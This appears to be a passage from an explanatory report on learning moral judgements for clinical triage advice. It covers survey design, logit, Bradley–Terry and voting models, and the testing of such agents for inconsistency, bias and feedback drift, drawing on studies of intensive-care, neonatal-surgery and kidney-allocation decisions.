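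Models trained on the factual answers predicted direct judgements less accurately and flagged too many violations. Their accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong judgement could harm someone. In triage, though, giving one patient the benefit of the doubt may deprive another patient of the bed, so the hospital should show judges both patients and ask which one should get it.

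Outcome labels can fail because they stand in for something that nobody measured. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but it predicted what each patient would cost. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

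A model can predict such a label accurately and still give bad advice. Balagopalan and colleagues mention a similar problem with COMPAS, a system for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Its developers trained it on rearrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime. A hospital would make the same mistake if it used length of stay to measure how sick patients were, because some patients stay longer for lack of anyone to look after them at home.

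### What the questions leave out

Many models of moral judgement give each feature a fixed weight and add up the results. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a donated kidney, and found that people often didn't reason this way. Half of the participants applied thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before using it. One participant cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether one child suffers it or two. A fixed weight per dependant can't represent this view, because it makes the second child count as much as the first.

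Other participants started with the feature they considered most important and looked at the next one only if the patients were close on the first. Some thought dependants mattered only if they were young, so the weight of one feature depended on another. People also valued the same feature for different reasons. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgency, and others thought that whoever had waited longest deserved a turn. These two groups would agree on many cases but disagree about a patient who had waited for years in fairly good health.

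Four participants changed their minds about something they had said earlier, and six were unsure of their judgements. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that models trained on the same people's answers from different sessions can also make different predictions.

Weights may still be useful. When Keswani and colleagues presented five ways of deciding in the interviews, many participants said that weighing the features and adding them up was closest to their own, although they couldn't give exact weights. Participants may also have seemed less settled than they would on easier cases, because the researchers had picked two of the three comparisons after people in an earlier study often changed their answers to them. Because people differ so much, Keswani and colleagues recommend modelling each person separately, and *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to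 Improve AI Alignment* (2025) does this with choices between kidney patients.

Some moral views can't be expressed in an answer about two patients. Suppose a doctor wants men and women to have equal access to intensive care over the year. Whether the 72-year-old woman should get tonight's bed then depends partly on who got the others. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show mathematically that answers to case-by-case comparisons can contain no sign of even the strongest preferences of this kind. A hospital can avoid this by also asking people to compare whole policies and their results over a year. Keswani and colleagues cite work by Johnston and colleagues that used comparisons between policies.

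Flanigan and Si also question forcing people to choose. A judge may be torn between two strong priorities or may see no important difference between the options. If the survey requires an answer, the judge may pick one arbitrarily, and the model will treat it as a preference. In their simulations, letting simulated judges report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Real judges, unlike simulated ones, might also report indecision to avoid painful cases.

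People can also correct what a model infers from their choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had people choose between two actions in a moral dilemma and then showed them, in plain language, what the model would infer, for instance that they like to keep personal matters private. They could then confirm or correct the inference. In an experiment with 450 people, such corrections improved the model's predictions of choices it hadn't seen.

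People could correct an inference but couldn't introduce a consideration that was missing from the list of possible preferences, which a language model had drawn up in advance. A hospital should therefore hold open interviews before it finalizes the attributes, and let the judges comment on the model's conclusions afterwards.

### A checklist for the data

Before anyone fits a model, the builder should do the following and keep the results where the doctors who use the agent can read them:

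- List the groups whose judgements the agent will learn, say who chose them, and name the affected groups that had no say.
- Report how many people received an invitation and how many finished, and store each group's answers separately.
- Keep the exact question and everything the judges saw, including whether they knew that beds were short.
- Check that the question matches the decision the agent will advise on. If the label is a proxy, compare it with a direct measure for different groups of patients.
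- Ask the staff who made past decisions which facts influenced them but never reached the file.
- Mark the treatments for which the hospital knows the outcomes of only some kinds of patients.
- In a choice experiment, check which attributes still vary together after the removal of implausible cases, and run a pilot with people like the final judges.
- Have several people judge the same cases, and keep their individual answers instead of only the majority's.
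- Let judges say that they can't decide, and ask whether they are torn, indifferent or missing a fact.

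## Fitting a model that turns judgements into recommendations

To produce a recommendation, a model needs weights that set how much each feature of a case counts relative to the others. The builder can choose these weights by hand or have a program estimate them from the judges' answers. Choosing them by hand is simpler, but it can easily produce a ranking of patients that nobody intended.

### A score set by hand

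Van der Waa and colleagues wrote a scoring rule for the two agents that made decisions themselves in the 2021 triage simulation. A patient starts with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average or 1 for mild. Before the session, the doctor answers four questions about whether a patient's age, profession, gender or family situation should affect priority. For each factor the doctor wants to count, patients in the favoured group gain 0.25 points and everyone else loses 0.25. Patients with at least 2.5 points go to intensive care, those with at least 1.5 but less than 2.5 go to the ward, and the rest go home.

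Suppose the doctor favours people under 60, medical staff and parents. A 45-year-old nurse with two children and average symptoms gets 2.75 points and goes to intensive care, while a 70-year-old retired teacher with no children gets 2.25 and goes to the ward despite having more severe symptoms.

If the doctor had favoured only people under 60, the teacher would have been ahead by 2.75 to 2.25. With two of the three priorities, both patients would have had 2.5. The third answer reverses their order, and a doctor who sees only the questions can't know that. The researchers set the amount by which to favour people at 0.25, which is as much a moral judgement as the doctor's choice of whom to favour. The score also ignores general fitness, although the participants could see it and it affected how the simulated patients fared.

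Still, a score like this needs no data, and anyone can check it by hand. A hospital that wants one should work out which pairs of patients swap ranks when a weight changes slightly, and ask its doctors whether they accept the result.

### How a logit model works

A logit model gets its weights from what the judges chose. It gives each option a score, which is a weighted sum of the case's features, and converts the scores into the probability that a judge would choose each option:

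score of an option = constant + (weight × level of the first feature) + (weight × level of the second feature) + …

probability of an option = e^score ÷ the sum of e^score for all the options

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score gives a positive number, and dividing each of these numbers by their sum gives probabilities that add up to 1. To find the weights, a program starts with a guess, calculates the probability of the judges' actual choices under that guess, and adjusts the weights until it can't raise that probability any further.

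Thoral and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their experiment on life-sustaining treatment, in which 36 doctors each decided 25 cases. Withdrawing treatment is the baseline and has a score of 0. Each of the twelve criteria has one weight for continuing treatment and another for continuing it for a trial week. Each of these two options also has a constant, so the program had to estimate 26 numbers from 900 decisions.

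Each step up the age scale (40, 55, 70 and 85 years) has a weight of −1.85 for continuing and −0.971 for a trial. One step therefore multiplies the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing by about 0.16 (e^−1.85), and the odds of a trial rather than withdrawing by about 0.38 (e^−0.971).

Suppose 40% of doctors would continue treating a certain 55-year-old, 40% would choose a trial and 20% would withdraw treatment. For an otherwise identical 70-year-old, we multiply the figure for continuing by 0.16 and the figure for a trial by 0.38, and leave the figure for withdrawing unchanged, which gives 6.4, 15.2 and 20. Dividing each by their total gives shares of about 15%, 37% and 48%.

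The constants, 7.28 for continuing and 3.55 for a trial, set the starting point. For a 40-year-old at the lowest level of every other criterion, the model predicts that 98% of doctors would continue. The figure falls only to 94% if the same patient is 55, but to 66% at 85. If the 85-year-old would also most likely find physical disability unacceptable, it falls to 14%. A weight changes the prediction little when nearly all doctors agree and a lot when they are divided, so nobody can tell from the weight alone how much age matters for a particular patient.

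### What the weights can hide

Age was among the most important criteria in the Amsterdam model, along with the views of the patient or family on living with a disability. Thoral and colleagues measured importance by the largest effect a criterion could have. For age, this is three steps of 1.85, or 5.55. The views on disability have only two levels, so their largest effect is one step of 3.28. If the experiment had covered only ages 55 and 70, age would have ranked well below those views, even with the same weight per step. A ranking of criteria therefore depends partly on the range of cases the builder chose.

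The model also gives every step on a scale the same effect. When the researchers allowed the steps to differ, age, life expectancy, lung damage and kidney damage all had uneven effects. They kept the simpler version because it was easier to interpret. This choice is questionable for a criterion as influential as age, since three separate weights for the age groups would be easy to read.

The doctors had expected the length of the remaining stay in intensive care to affect their decisions, but it had no significant effect. Either they were wrong about their own reasoning or the invented cases gave them too little context to use that information. The model can't distinguish between these explanations because, as Thoral and colleagues acknowledge, it shows which criteria affected the decisions but not why.

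They report a good fit, with a McFadden's ρ² of 0.25. This measure compares the probabilities the model gives to the doctors' actual choices with those from random guessing. The paper's figures imply that the model gave these choices an average probability of about 45% (geometric mean), compared with 33% for guessing among three options. Much of the remaining error may come from disagreement among the doctors, which no single set of weights can remove.

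One such disagreement was between the 26 specialists and the ten fellows, who were doctors training in intensive care. Frailty had a weight of −0.699 among specialists and −3.08 among fellows, so each step up in frailty multiplied the odds of continuing treatment by 0.50 for specialists and by 0.05 for fellows.

Comparing weights between the groups can mislead, because a logit model gives larger weights on every criterion to people who answer more consistently. Comparing frailty with age within each group avoids this problem. Fellows gave a step in frailty slightly more weight than a step in age (3.08 against 2.79), while specialists gave it less than half as much weight as age (0.699 against 1.76). So the fellows did seem to care more about frailty, though estimates from ten people are rough. Only frailty's weight differed significantly between the two groups after correction for the number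 of comparisons. The two hospitals did not differ significantly.

The finished system uses a single model for everyone, in which the weight of frailty is −1.08. It displays the percentage of colleagues who would make each decision. A doctor who sees that 60% would withdraw treatment from a frail patient can't tell whether specialists and fellows agree. A hospital could show the two groups separately, but it would need judgements from many more fellows to estimate the fellows' weights reliably.

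Thoral and colleagues did not test the system on real patients. The invented cases had no diagnosis and captured a single moment, whereas doctors reassess real patients repeatedly. The cases also left out staffing, demand for beds and earlier conversations with the family. Thoral and colleagues recommend checking the model with the public and patients' associations, because in similar experiments the public chose to withdraw treatment more often than doctors and nurses did. Four of the eleven authors own, co-founded or work for Councyl, the company that developed the method. The data and code are public, so independent researchers can check the results.

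### Comparing a model with past decisions

Researchers in Groningen have compared a model of this kind with decisions about real patients. The model concerns premature babies with necrotising enterocolitis, a severe intestinal disease, who will die without surgery. Up to half die during or soon after the operation, and many survivors have lasting problems with digestion or development. Doctors therefore have to advise the parents whether to choose surgery or comfort care.

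In the first version, ten Broeke and colleagues had 15 specialists judge 35 invented babies described by 14 factors. With only two options, the logit model needs one score, for recommending surgery. Compared with parents who preferred comfort care, doubtful parents added 1.729 to the score and parents who wanted surgery added 2.154. If 20% of the specialists would recommend surgery for a baby whose parents prefer comfort care, the model predicts 58% when the parents are doubtful and 68% when they want surgery. Persuading parents who prefer comfort care to become doubtful would therefore change the advice much more than persuading doubtful parents to want surgery.

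On average, the model's predictions were within 4.5 percentage points of the share of specialists who recommended surgery. This figure probably overstates how accurate the model would be for other babies, because the model had 22 adjustable numbers and only 35 different babies to match, and the researchers measured its accuracy on the same babies they had used to fit it.

van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues (2023), in *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis*, repeated the experiment with 62 experts from across the Netherlands. The prognosis from a brain ultrasound had the most influence, with 20% of the total possible effect of all the factors. Surgeons recommended surgery in 62% of their answers and neonatologists (specialists in newborns) in 57%. Among the four centres with the most participants, the figure ranged from 53% to 63%. A baby's chance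 of getting a recommendation for surgery may therefore depend partly on the hospital.

Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues (2025), in *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?*, compared two models' predictions with the treatment given to 40 babies in Groningen, half of whom had surgery and half comfort care. The local model was based on the judgements of 17 Groningen experts, and the national model on those of all 62 experts. The local model predicted that a median of 95% of experts would recommend surgery for the babies who had it, and 46% for those who received comfort care. The national model's medians were 97% and 68%.

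The builder needs a cut-off to turn a percentage into a recommendation. Verhoeven and colleagues tried every value from 1% to 99% and chose the point where each model did equally well on both groups of babies. With a cut-off of 76%, the local model matched 85% of the decisions. With a cut-off of 89%, the national model matched 80%. The models would probably do somewhat worse on new babies, because the cut-offs were chosen on the same 40 babies used to measure these matches.

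The cut-offs also show that the percentages need interpretation. Under both models' cut-offs, a result saying that 70% of experts would operate is a recommendation for comfort care, though a doctor would naturally read it as support for surgery. With a cut-off of 50%, the national model would have recommended surgery for at least three-quarters of the babies who received comfort care.

Another useful comparison is a rule that always recommends surgery. The researchers found 71 babies who had surgery and 20 who received comfort care, but included only the 20 most recent operations to make the groups equal. In the full group of 91, always recommending surgery would have matched 78% of the decisions. The national model's 80% is barely better, although always recommending surgery would not identify any babies who might be better off with comfort care.

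Four senior doctors from the same hospital filled in each baby's details from the records. Some details required judgement, such as whether lung function was weak or intermediate. The doctors could have known what had happened to the baby, and Verhoeven and colleagues warn that this may have influenced the ratings and made the models look more accurate.

At least one model's recommendation differed from the actual decision for nine babies. Three had surgery, as their parents had wanted, although both models recommended comfort care. Two of these babies died, and the third had normal cognitive development at age two. Five babies received comfort care although at least one model recommended surgery. The parents of three of them had preferred comfort care. The parents of a fourth wanted surgery, but the doctors decided against it. This baby weighed less than 500 grams and had a severe infection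 and a shortage of platelets that didn't respond to treatment. The model had no direct input for the infection or the platelets.

No agreed standard exists for the right decision, so these disagreements don't show that either the models or the doctors were wrong. They suggest that parents' wishes influenced the real decisions more than they influenced the models. Giving those wishes more weight in the models would bring them closer to the real decisions, but it would also make the advice circular. If parents want surgery, their wish raises the percentage of experts in favour, and a doctor may then quote that percentage to them as independent support. The software allows users to leave a factor blank, so a doctor could leave out the parents' wishes when calculating what experts think of the baby's medical situation, and then discuss the result with the parents.

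### Scores from pairwise comparisons

When judges choose between two patients instead of two treatments, the builder can use a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each kind of patient a positive score. The probability that a judge chooses patient A over patient B is A's score divided by the sum of both scores. This is another form of the logit model, in which each Bradley–Terry score replaces e^score in the earlier formula.

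*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* illustrates this with three patients and 100 answers for each pair. Judges chose A over B 63 times, A over C 72 times and B over C 58 times. With A's score set to 1, the model estimates 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59 choices, each off by one because two adjustable scores have to fit three percentages.

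In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Several sets may tie, and someone must then decide which patients to favour. Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 online workers which characteristics ought to matter. The three most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers gave each characteristic two levels: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. The combinations made eight kinds of patient, and another 289 workers compared all 28 possible pairs.

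The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got a score of 1, and the same patient aged 70 got 0.07. The model therefore predicts that about 93% of people would choose the younger one. The scores measure how widely people share a preference, not how much is at stake, so they don't show that saving the younger patient is 14 times as valuable. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) make this point in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. If nine out of ten people prefer one patient, they may each see only a small advantage.

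Freedman and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using the scores only to break ties. Nobody had asked the workers whether two young patients should come before three old ones, so the algorithm never gives up a transplant to favour a preferred patient. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the simulated results hardly changed, so tie-breaking depended almost entirely on the ranking.

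The tie-breaking scores still had a large effect on individual patients. In five-year simulations, the ordinary algorithm found a match for about 62% of each kind of patient. With the scores, the overall percentage stayed the same, but the most preferred patients got a match nearly twice as often as the least preferred. Almost all of the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types. For a hospital, using values "only to break ties" can therefore still be a major policy if ties are common among the patients who have the fewest other chances.

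The paper also gives a second set of scores, which the researchers calculated by adding up the effects of the three characteristics. In the first set, a young light drinker with cancer in remission ranks ahead of a healthy young heavy drinker, as in the workers' answers, but in the second set the order is reversed. Adding up the effects shouldn't cause this reversal, because light drinkers won more comparisons overall than patients without cancer, so two of the estimates may have been swapped. The simulations used the first set. Published weights may contain mistakes, so a builder should check that a model reproduces the obvious patterns in the answers before using it.

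### Combining judges by vote

A single set of weights hides disagreement between judges, so a builder can instead fit a model to each judge and have the models vote on every new case, as the food charity did. Noothigattu and colleagues developed this idea with answers from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. About 1.3 million people had made more than 18 million comparisons. The program learns a model of each voter's preferences and merges these models into one. For each new case, it applies a voting rule to the preferences that the merged model predicts for the available options.

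The choice of voting rule can decide the outcome. Suppose ten raters rank the three kinds of care for one patient as follows:

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Intensive care | Ward | Home |
| 3 | Ward | Home | Intensive care |
| 3 | Home | Ward | Intensive care |

If only first choices count, as they did for the advisory agent in the triage simulation, intensive care wins with four votes, but the other six of the ten raters rank it last. Under the Borda count, which the food charity used, each first place is worth two points and each second place one, so the ward gets 13 points, home gets 9 and intensive care gets 8. The ward also wins direct votes against intensive care, by 6 to 4, and home, by 7 to 3. To use the Borda count, the hospital would need to ask its raters for full rankings, which the simulation did not collect.

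Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule often makes no difference. If the merged model belongs to either of two standard types, the option with the highest typical value wins or ties for first under many common rules, including both described above. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends this result to other definitions of when one option is better than another. It also warns against letting judges gain by lying about their preferences or voting more than once.

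This proof offers limited reassurance. It can't apply to the ten raters directly, since the two rules pick different winners. The raters' rankings fall into distinct groups that neither standard model can represent. Merging the rankings into such a model would make the rules agree, but only by removing the disagreement between raters. A hospital that wants to know when its judges are divided should therefore keep the individual models and count each one's vote separately.

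The models will sometimes predict a judge's ranking wrongly. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves that the Borda count is robust to such errors, meaning that it will probably pick the same option from the predicted rankings as from the true ones. The paper also proves that a large family of rules based on majorities between pairs of options is not robust.

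This can happen with the ten raters. Suppose the models wrongly predict that two of the three raters who put home first would put intensive care second and the ward third. Intensive care now beats the ward by 6 to 4, the ward still beats home, and home still beats intensive care. Each option loses to one of the others, so there is no majority winner. The ward still wins the Borda count, with 11 points against 10 for intensive care and 9 for home, but its lead has shrunk from four points to one, and further errors could reverse it.

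### Principles and free text

All of these models need a fixed list of features, which limits them to one kind of decision. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier et al., 2022) describes METHAD, an algorithm meant to get past this limit. It is based on principles widely used in medical ethics, such as doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. The model is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for a consideration and the weight of each link determines how strongly one consideration raises or lowers another. Machine learning adjusts the weights until the network's answers come close to ethicists' judgements of the same cases.

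The advantage is that the same network can handle a question about refusing a blood transfusion and one about stopping treatment. But someone has to enter how much a treatment would benefit the patient or how capable the patient is of deciding, and two careful doctors may enter different values. People therefore make much of the moral judgement before the model runs. The approach is also little help in deciding who gets the last bed unless someone extends it to weigh one patient's claim against another's.

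A language model does not need a list of features. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained one called Delphi on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. A user types a description of an action, and Delphi produces a short verdict, for instance that the action is wrong. It can respond to situations that are not in its training data, and a small addition to the description can rightly change its verdict, as when "helping a friend" becomes "helping a friend spread false news".

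In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected mainly that Delphi summarises what a group of people judged to be right and presents the summary as a verdict on what is right. Most of those people may share a prejudice, and a short verdict gives no reasons to examine. They were also concerned that nobody is clearly accountable for a judgement that a model has put together from many strangers' answers.

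Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype for describing people's moral judgements and that nobody should use it for advice. In *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement through the Delphi Experiment* (2025), they describe it as a system for predicting the judgements of US participants, and acknowledge that it has limited cultural awareness and is prone to bias. They also explore combining what it learned with explicit moral rules.

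The reply is a fair defence of Delphi as research, but not as an adviser to a hospital on who gets the last bed. Part of the criticism applies to the logit model, which also turns a group's choices into a number. But with the logit model, a hospital can see which doctors made those choices, which features they considered and how much weight each feature received. With Delphi, a doctor can't tell whether a verdict changed because of a morally important detail or an irrelevant change in wording. General-purpose language models, which aren't trained specifically on moral judgements, raise similar problems when people use them as advisers.

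### Choosing a model for the hospital

| Method | What the builder needs | How a doctor can check it | Which cases it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score set by hand | Agreement on the weights | Recalculate the score | One kind of decision, with listed features |
| Logit model | Several hundred choices from a planned experiment | Inspect the weights and try changing one feature | New combinations of the features tested |
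| Bradley–Terry scores | Many comparisons between the same profiles | Compare predictions with the actual choices | Only the profiles judged, unless the scores depend on features |
| Individual models with a vote | A few dozen comparisons from each judge | See how each judge's model ranks the options | The same cases as the individual models |
| Network of principles | Cases that ethicists have already judged | Inspect the links and question the inputs | Many clinical dilemmas, if someone can rate them |
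| Language model trained on judgements | A very large collection of judgements | Reword the description and compare the verdicts | Almost anything a user can describe, with no assurance of quality |

Models with a wider range are generally less legible. The hospital has little reason to give up legibility for range when allocating the last intensive-care bed, because the decision recurs, the relevant features are mostly known, and a few dozen colleagues can each judge enough pairs of patients for a logit model. The builder should fit one model for each group of judges, such as specialists, trainees and local residents, and let the same difference in a feature like age matter more at some points on the scale than at others. If each person gives enough answers, individual models are better still.

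The builder must also decide what percentage of the judges would have to favour a patient before the agent recommends that patient. If the agent only needs a majority, it will make the same recommendation when 51% favour the man as when 95% do. A better rule would set a range, perhaps from 40% to 60%, in which the agent reports that the judges are divided and recommends neither patient. It could do the same when the groups' models favour different patients. The hospital should set this range before it sees how the model performs, and get the agreement of the doctors who will use the agent.

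## Testing learned judgements for error and bias

A model can match its judges closely and still give advice that they or the patients would have good reason to reject. Testers have to define what counts as a fault, then check for it before the agent goes into use. People use the word "bias" for three different things.

### Three meanings of bias

The people surveyed may not represent those whose judgement should count. If 30 trainees and five specialists answered the survey, the agent will mostly recommend what trainees would do, even if everyone answered carefully. The remedy is to ask more specialists or give their answers more weight.

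A factor may also affect the recommendation when it shouldn't. Suppose the judges slightly favour married patients, and the agent therefore does too. Asking more people won't help if most of them share the preference, so somebody has to decide which factors may count. This is harder for age than for marital status, because one hospital may regard any weight on age as discrimination, while another may think it fair to favour people who haven't yet had a long life.

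Finally, judges' decisions may differ systematically from those they would make on reflection. They might pick whichever patient comes first on the form, or refuse to move a patient out of a bed they would never have given him. Testers can look for this by asking the same question in two forms, then showing judges both answers and letting them reconsider, since they might reject one.

Measuring how often the model agrees with its judges shows whether it has learned what they think, but not whether it has any of these faults. The other tests mean little if the model hasn't learned the judges' views.

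### How well a model can match its judges

The builder should set some cases aside before fitting the model and then check its predictions on them. All the answers about one pair of patients should go into either the fitting set or the test set, because a model fitted to ten doctors' answers about a pair will easily predict an eleventh doctor's answer. Setting aside all the answers from some doctors as well shows whether the model can predict the answers of colleagues who never took part.

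A score of 100% is not a sensible target, because people don't always agree with themselves. Suppose a doctor judges the same pairs of patients twice, some weeks apart, and makes the same choice 85% of the time. Assume that she has a settled view of each pair, gives it with probability p, and otherwise slips, and that a slip on one occasion makes a slip on the other no more likely. She repeats her choice if she gives her settled view both times or slips both times:

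p² + (1 − p)² = 0.85

p = (1 + √0.70) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.918

A model that always predicted her settled view would therefore match about 92% of her answers, and no model could do better. This limit is higher than 85% because she could slip on either of two answers in the repeat test, while a comparison with the model involves only one of her answers.

The true ceiling may be lower. If the doctor is certain about 70% of the pairs and in effect tosses a coin over the other 30%, she will also repeat her choice 85% of the time (all of the 70% and half of the 30%), but no model can match more than 85% of her answers. A model that scores 84% would be close to the ceiling for this doctor, but would still have room to improve for a doctor whose slips are spread evenly across the pairs. Builders should repeat both easy and hard cases, and work out a ceiling for each kind.

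In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues measured how often people change their answers to the same moral cases. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including the same six pairs of patients, with the order of the patients and their features varied. In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, people almost never changed their answers about the three easy pairs. For the three controversial pairs, they made their more frequent choice 86% to 88% of the time. Only five participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

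These percentages are already upper limits on a model's accuracy, so a builder shouldn't put them through the calculation above. Even a model that knew each participant's usual choice would get 12% to 14% of the answers about the controversial pairs wrong. The method also makes indecisive people look more consistent than they are. Someone who tossed a coin over the same pair six times would make the more frequent choice 66% of the time on average, although no model could predict more than half of the tosses.

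Participants don't seem to have changed their answers out of haste. For one controversial pair of patients, they spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. They changed their answers more when the two patients came out nearly equal under the weights they gave to the features. This is a problem for anyone building an agent, because close cases reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, and they are also the cases on which a doctor is most likely to want advice.

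Boerstler and colleagues also fitted separate models to different sessions of the same person. These models agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. People are probably more consistent than the 80% suggests, because each single-session model had only about 60 answers to learn from. Even for an artificial judge that followed a fixed rule without error, single-session models agreed only 89% of the time. The models of different people drew on all their sessions, so the 73% is not directly comparable with the 80%.

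*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people through at least three sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. A model should ignore the change if they were tired and follow it if they had reached a clearer view. Keswani and colleagues point out that no one can tell the two apart from choices alone, so the hospital would have to ask the judges.

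A small test also gives an imprecise score. With 100 independent test answers, a model whose true match rate is 85% could easily score anywhere from 78% to 92%. About 1,200 answers would narrow this range to two points either way. Few hospitals will collect that many, so they should report the range as well as the score.

### Groups of judges

A model can have a high average score even if it has failed to learn one group's views. For example, if specialists give 80% of the test answers and the model matches them 92% of the time, while trainees give the other 20% and it matches them 72% of the time, its overall score is still 88%. The difference between specialists and trainees in the intensive-care model shows that such gaps are possible within one profession.

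Low agreement with a group doesn't prove that the model misrepresents it, because the group's members may be less consistent. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each participant and found that its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and weights were both unstable than for people whose answers and weights were both stable. The tester therefore needs a separate ceiling on agreement for each group, based on how often its members repeat their own choices. If trainees repeat their choices as often as specialists do, but the model agrees with trainees 20 points less often, it has learned the wrong weights for trainees.

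### Changing one feature at a time

A tester can find out whether a feature affects the recommendation by changing only that feature. For example, the tester could change the 72-year-old woman's age to 45 but keep her chances of survival at 50% in the bed and 10% on the ward. If the agent now recommends her for the bed, age affects the recommendation independently of the survival estimates. A second test should let those estimates change with her age, because age may also affect the recommendation through them.

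*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) describes a simulator that applies this method to allocating hospital beds after a disaster. Patients come in pairs with the same illness and story, differing only in one demographic attribute. The simulation compares one language model that makes and audits the whole decision with nine that divide assessment, allocation and auditing among them. Testing only the component that ranks patients would miss bias introduced at an earlier stage and corrections made at a later one.

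To identify a bias, a tester needs to know which way the recommendations changed as well as how many changed. Suppose a tester changes the patient's sex in 200 cases and the recommendation changes in 20. If ten of the changes favour men and ten favour women, the agent is unstable. If 18 favour men, the agent is unstable and probably also biased against women. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the tester should first run the unchanged cases several times to measure how much the recommendations vary by chance.

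An agent that isn't given a person's sex or ethnicity will always pass such a test, but it may still treat people unequally. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) notes that the American algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs had no explicit racial input. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites work by Zhang in which language models for emergency triage still showed bias after explicit demographic identifiers were removed, because other details in the clinical text served as proxies for them.

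Testers can look for these proxies by trying to predict a patient's ethnicity from the information the agent receives, by changing only a suspected proxy, such as the postcode, or by comparing the recommendations for real patients from different groups who were equally ill. They also need to test a wide range of characteristics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises an audit of emergency triage in which homelessness, psychiatric history, substance use, age and frequent visits led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. A hospital that had tested only for race would have missed these harmful changes. In another audit, stigmatising language about the patient made the recommended treatment less aggressive, and the effect grew with the amount of such language.

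An explanation can be biased even when the recommendation stays the same. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model given a patient's background may add assumptions about lifestyle, pain or willingness to take medicine. A doctor who reads that a homeless patient is unlikely to follow treatment may choose different care even though the agent's recommendation has not changed. Testers should read the explanations in matched pairs, preferably without knowing which case each one describes.

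Some changes are legitimate. For instance, a patient's sex can affect which diagnoses are likely. Before they see the results, clinicians should write down which differences they consider justified, because it is easy to invent a medical reason afterwards.

### Unfamiliar cases

The Amsterdam doctors judged patients aged 40 to 85. Their model would still produce a percentage for a patient of 22, using an equation fitted to older patients that may not hold for younger ones. The doctor could not tell from the percentage that the patient was outside the original age range.

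A test on randomly chosen cases won't reveal this weakness, because those cases resemble the ones used to fit the model. The builder should instead leave out a whole range of cases, for example by fitting the model to patients aged 40 to 70 and checking its predictions for 85-year-olds. If the model fails, the agent shouldn't give advice about patients outside the age range used to fit it. The same test works for combinations of features, such as patients who are both young and frail.

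The hospital should also ask its doctors for cases the builder is unlikely to have thought of. One patient might have refused ventilation but not other intensive care, or two patients might be mother and child. When the agent has no input for the fact that matters most, it should give no recommendation, but it often can't detect such a case.

### When the agent's advice returns as data

Once the agent is in use, its advice affects the decisions that the hospital records. If the hospital later retrains the agent on those decisions, it will partly be learning from its own earlier advice.

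Suppose that without advice the doctors would give the bed to the younger patient in 60% of a certain kind of case. The agent learns this and always recommends the younger patient. If its advice changes 30% of the decisions that would have gone the other way, its recommendation will match 72% of recorded decisions instead of 60%. The agent will seem more accurate, although nobody's judgement has improved.

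The figure will stay at 72% as long as the doctors' own views don't change. But new doctors learn from what they see on the ward. If the next group would choose the younger patient 72% of the time without advice, and follows the advice as often as their predecessors did, the figure will rise to 80%. After another round it will reach 86%, and a modest majority will have become close to a rule without anyone deciding to adopt it.

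This depends on the advice changing decisions, as it did for many of the professionals in the 2021 triage simulation. Boerstler and colleagues also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which people's choices between kidney patients varied with the type and source of feedback they received.

Judgements can also drift without any influence from the agent. Keswani and colleagues found that, for participants whose answers and weights were both unstable, personal models made more errors as the participants answered more questions after the session used to train the models. This happened for three of the four sessions tested. The study covered a couple of weeks, but a hospital may use a model for years.

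To separate the two kinds of drift, the hospital can ask a panel of doctors who don't use the agent to judge the same invented cases every year. If the panel's answers change, views in the profession have probably changed. If only the ward's decisions change, the agent may be the cause. The hospital should also record whether a doctor saw the agent's advice before deciding, and exclude those decisions from the retraining data if so. Recording the doctor's opinion before the advice appears is a useful substitute, but a year of working with the agent may already have moved that opinion closer to its advice.

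### Moral advice from general-purpose language models

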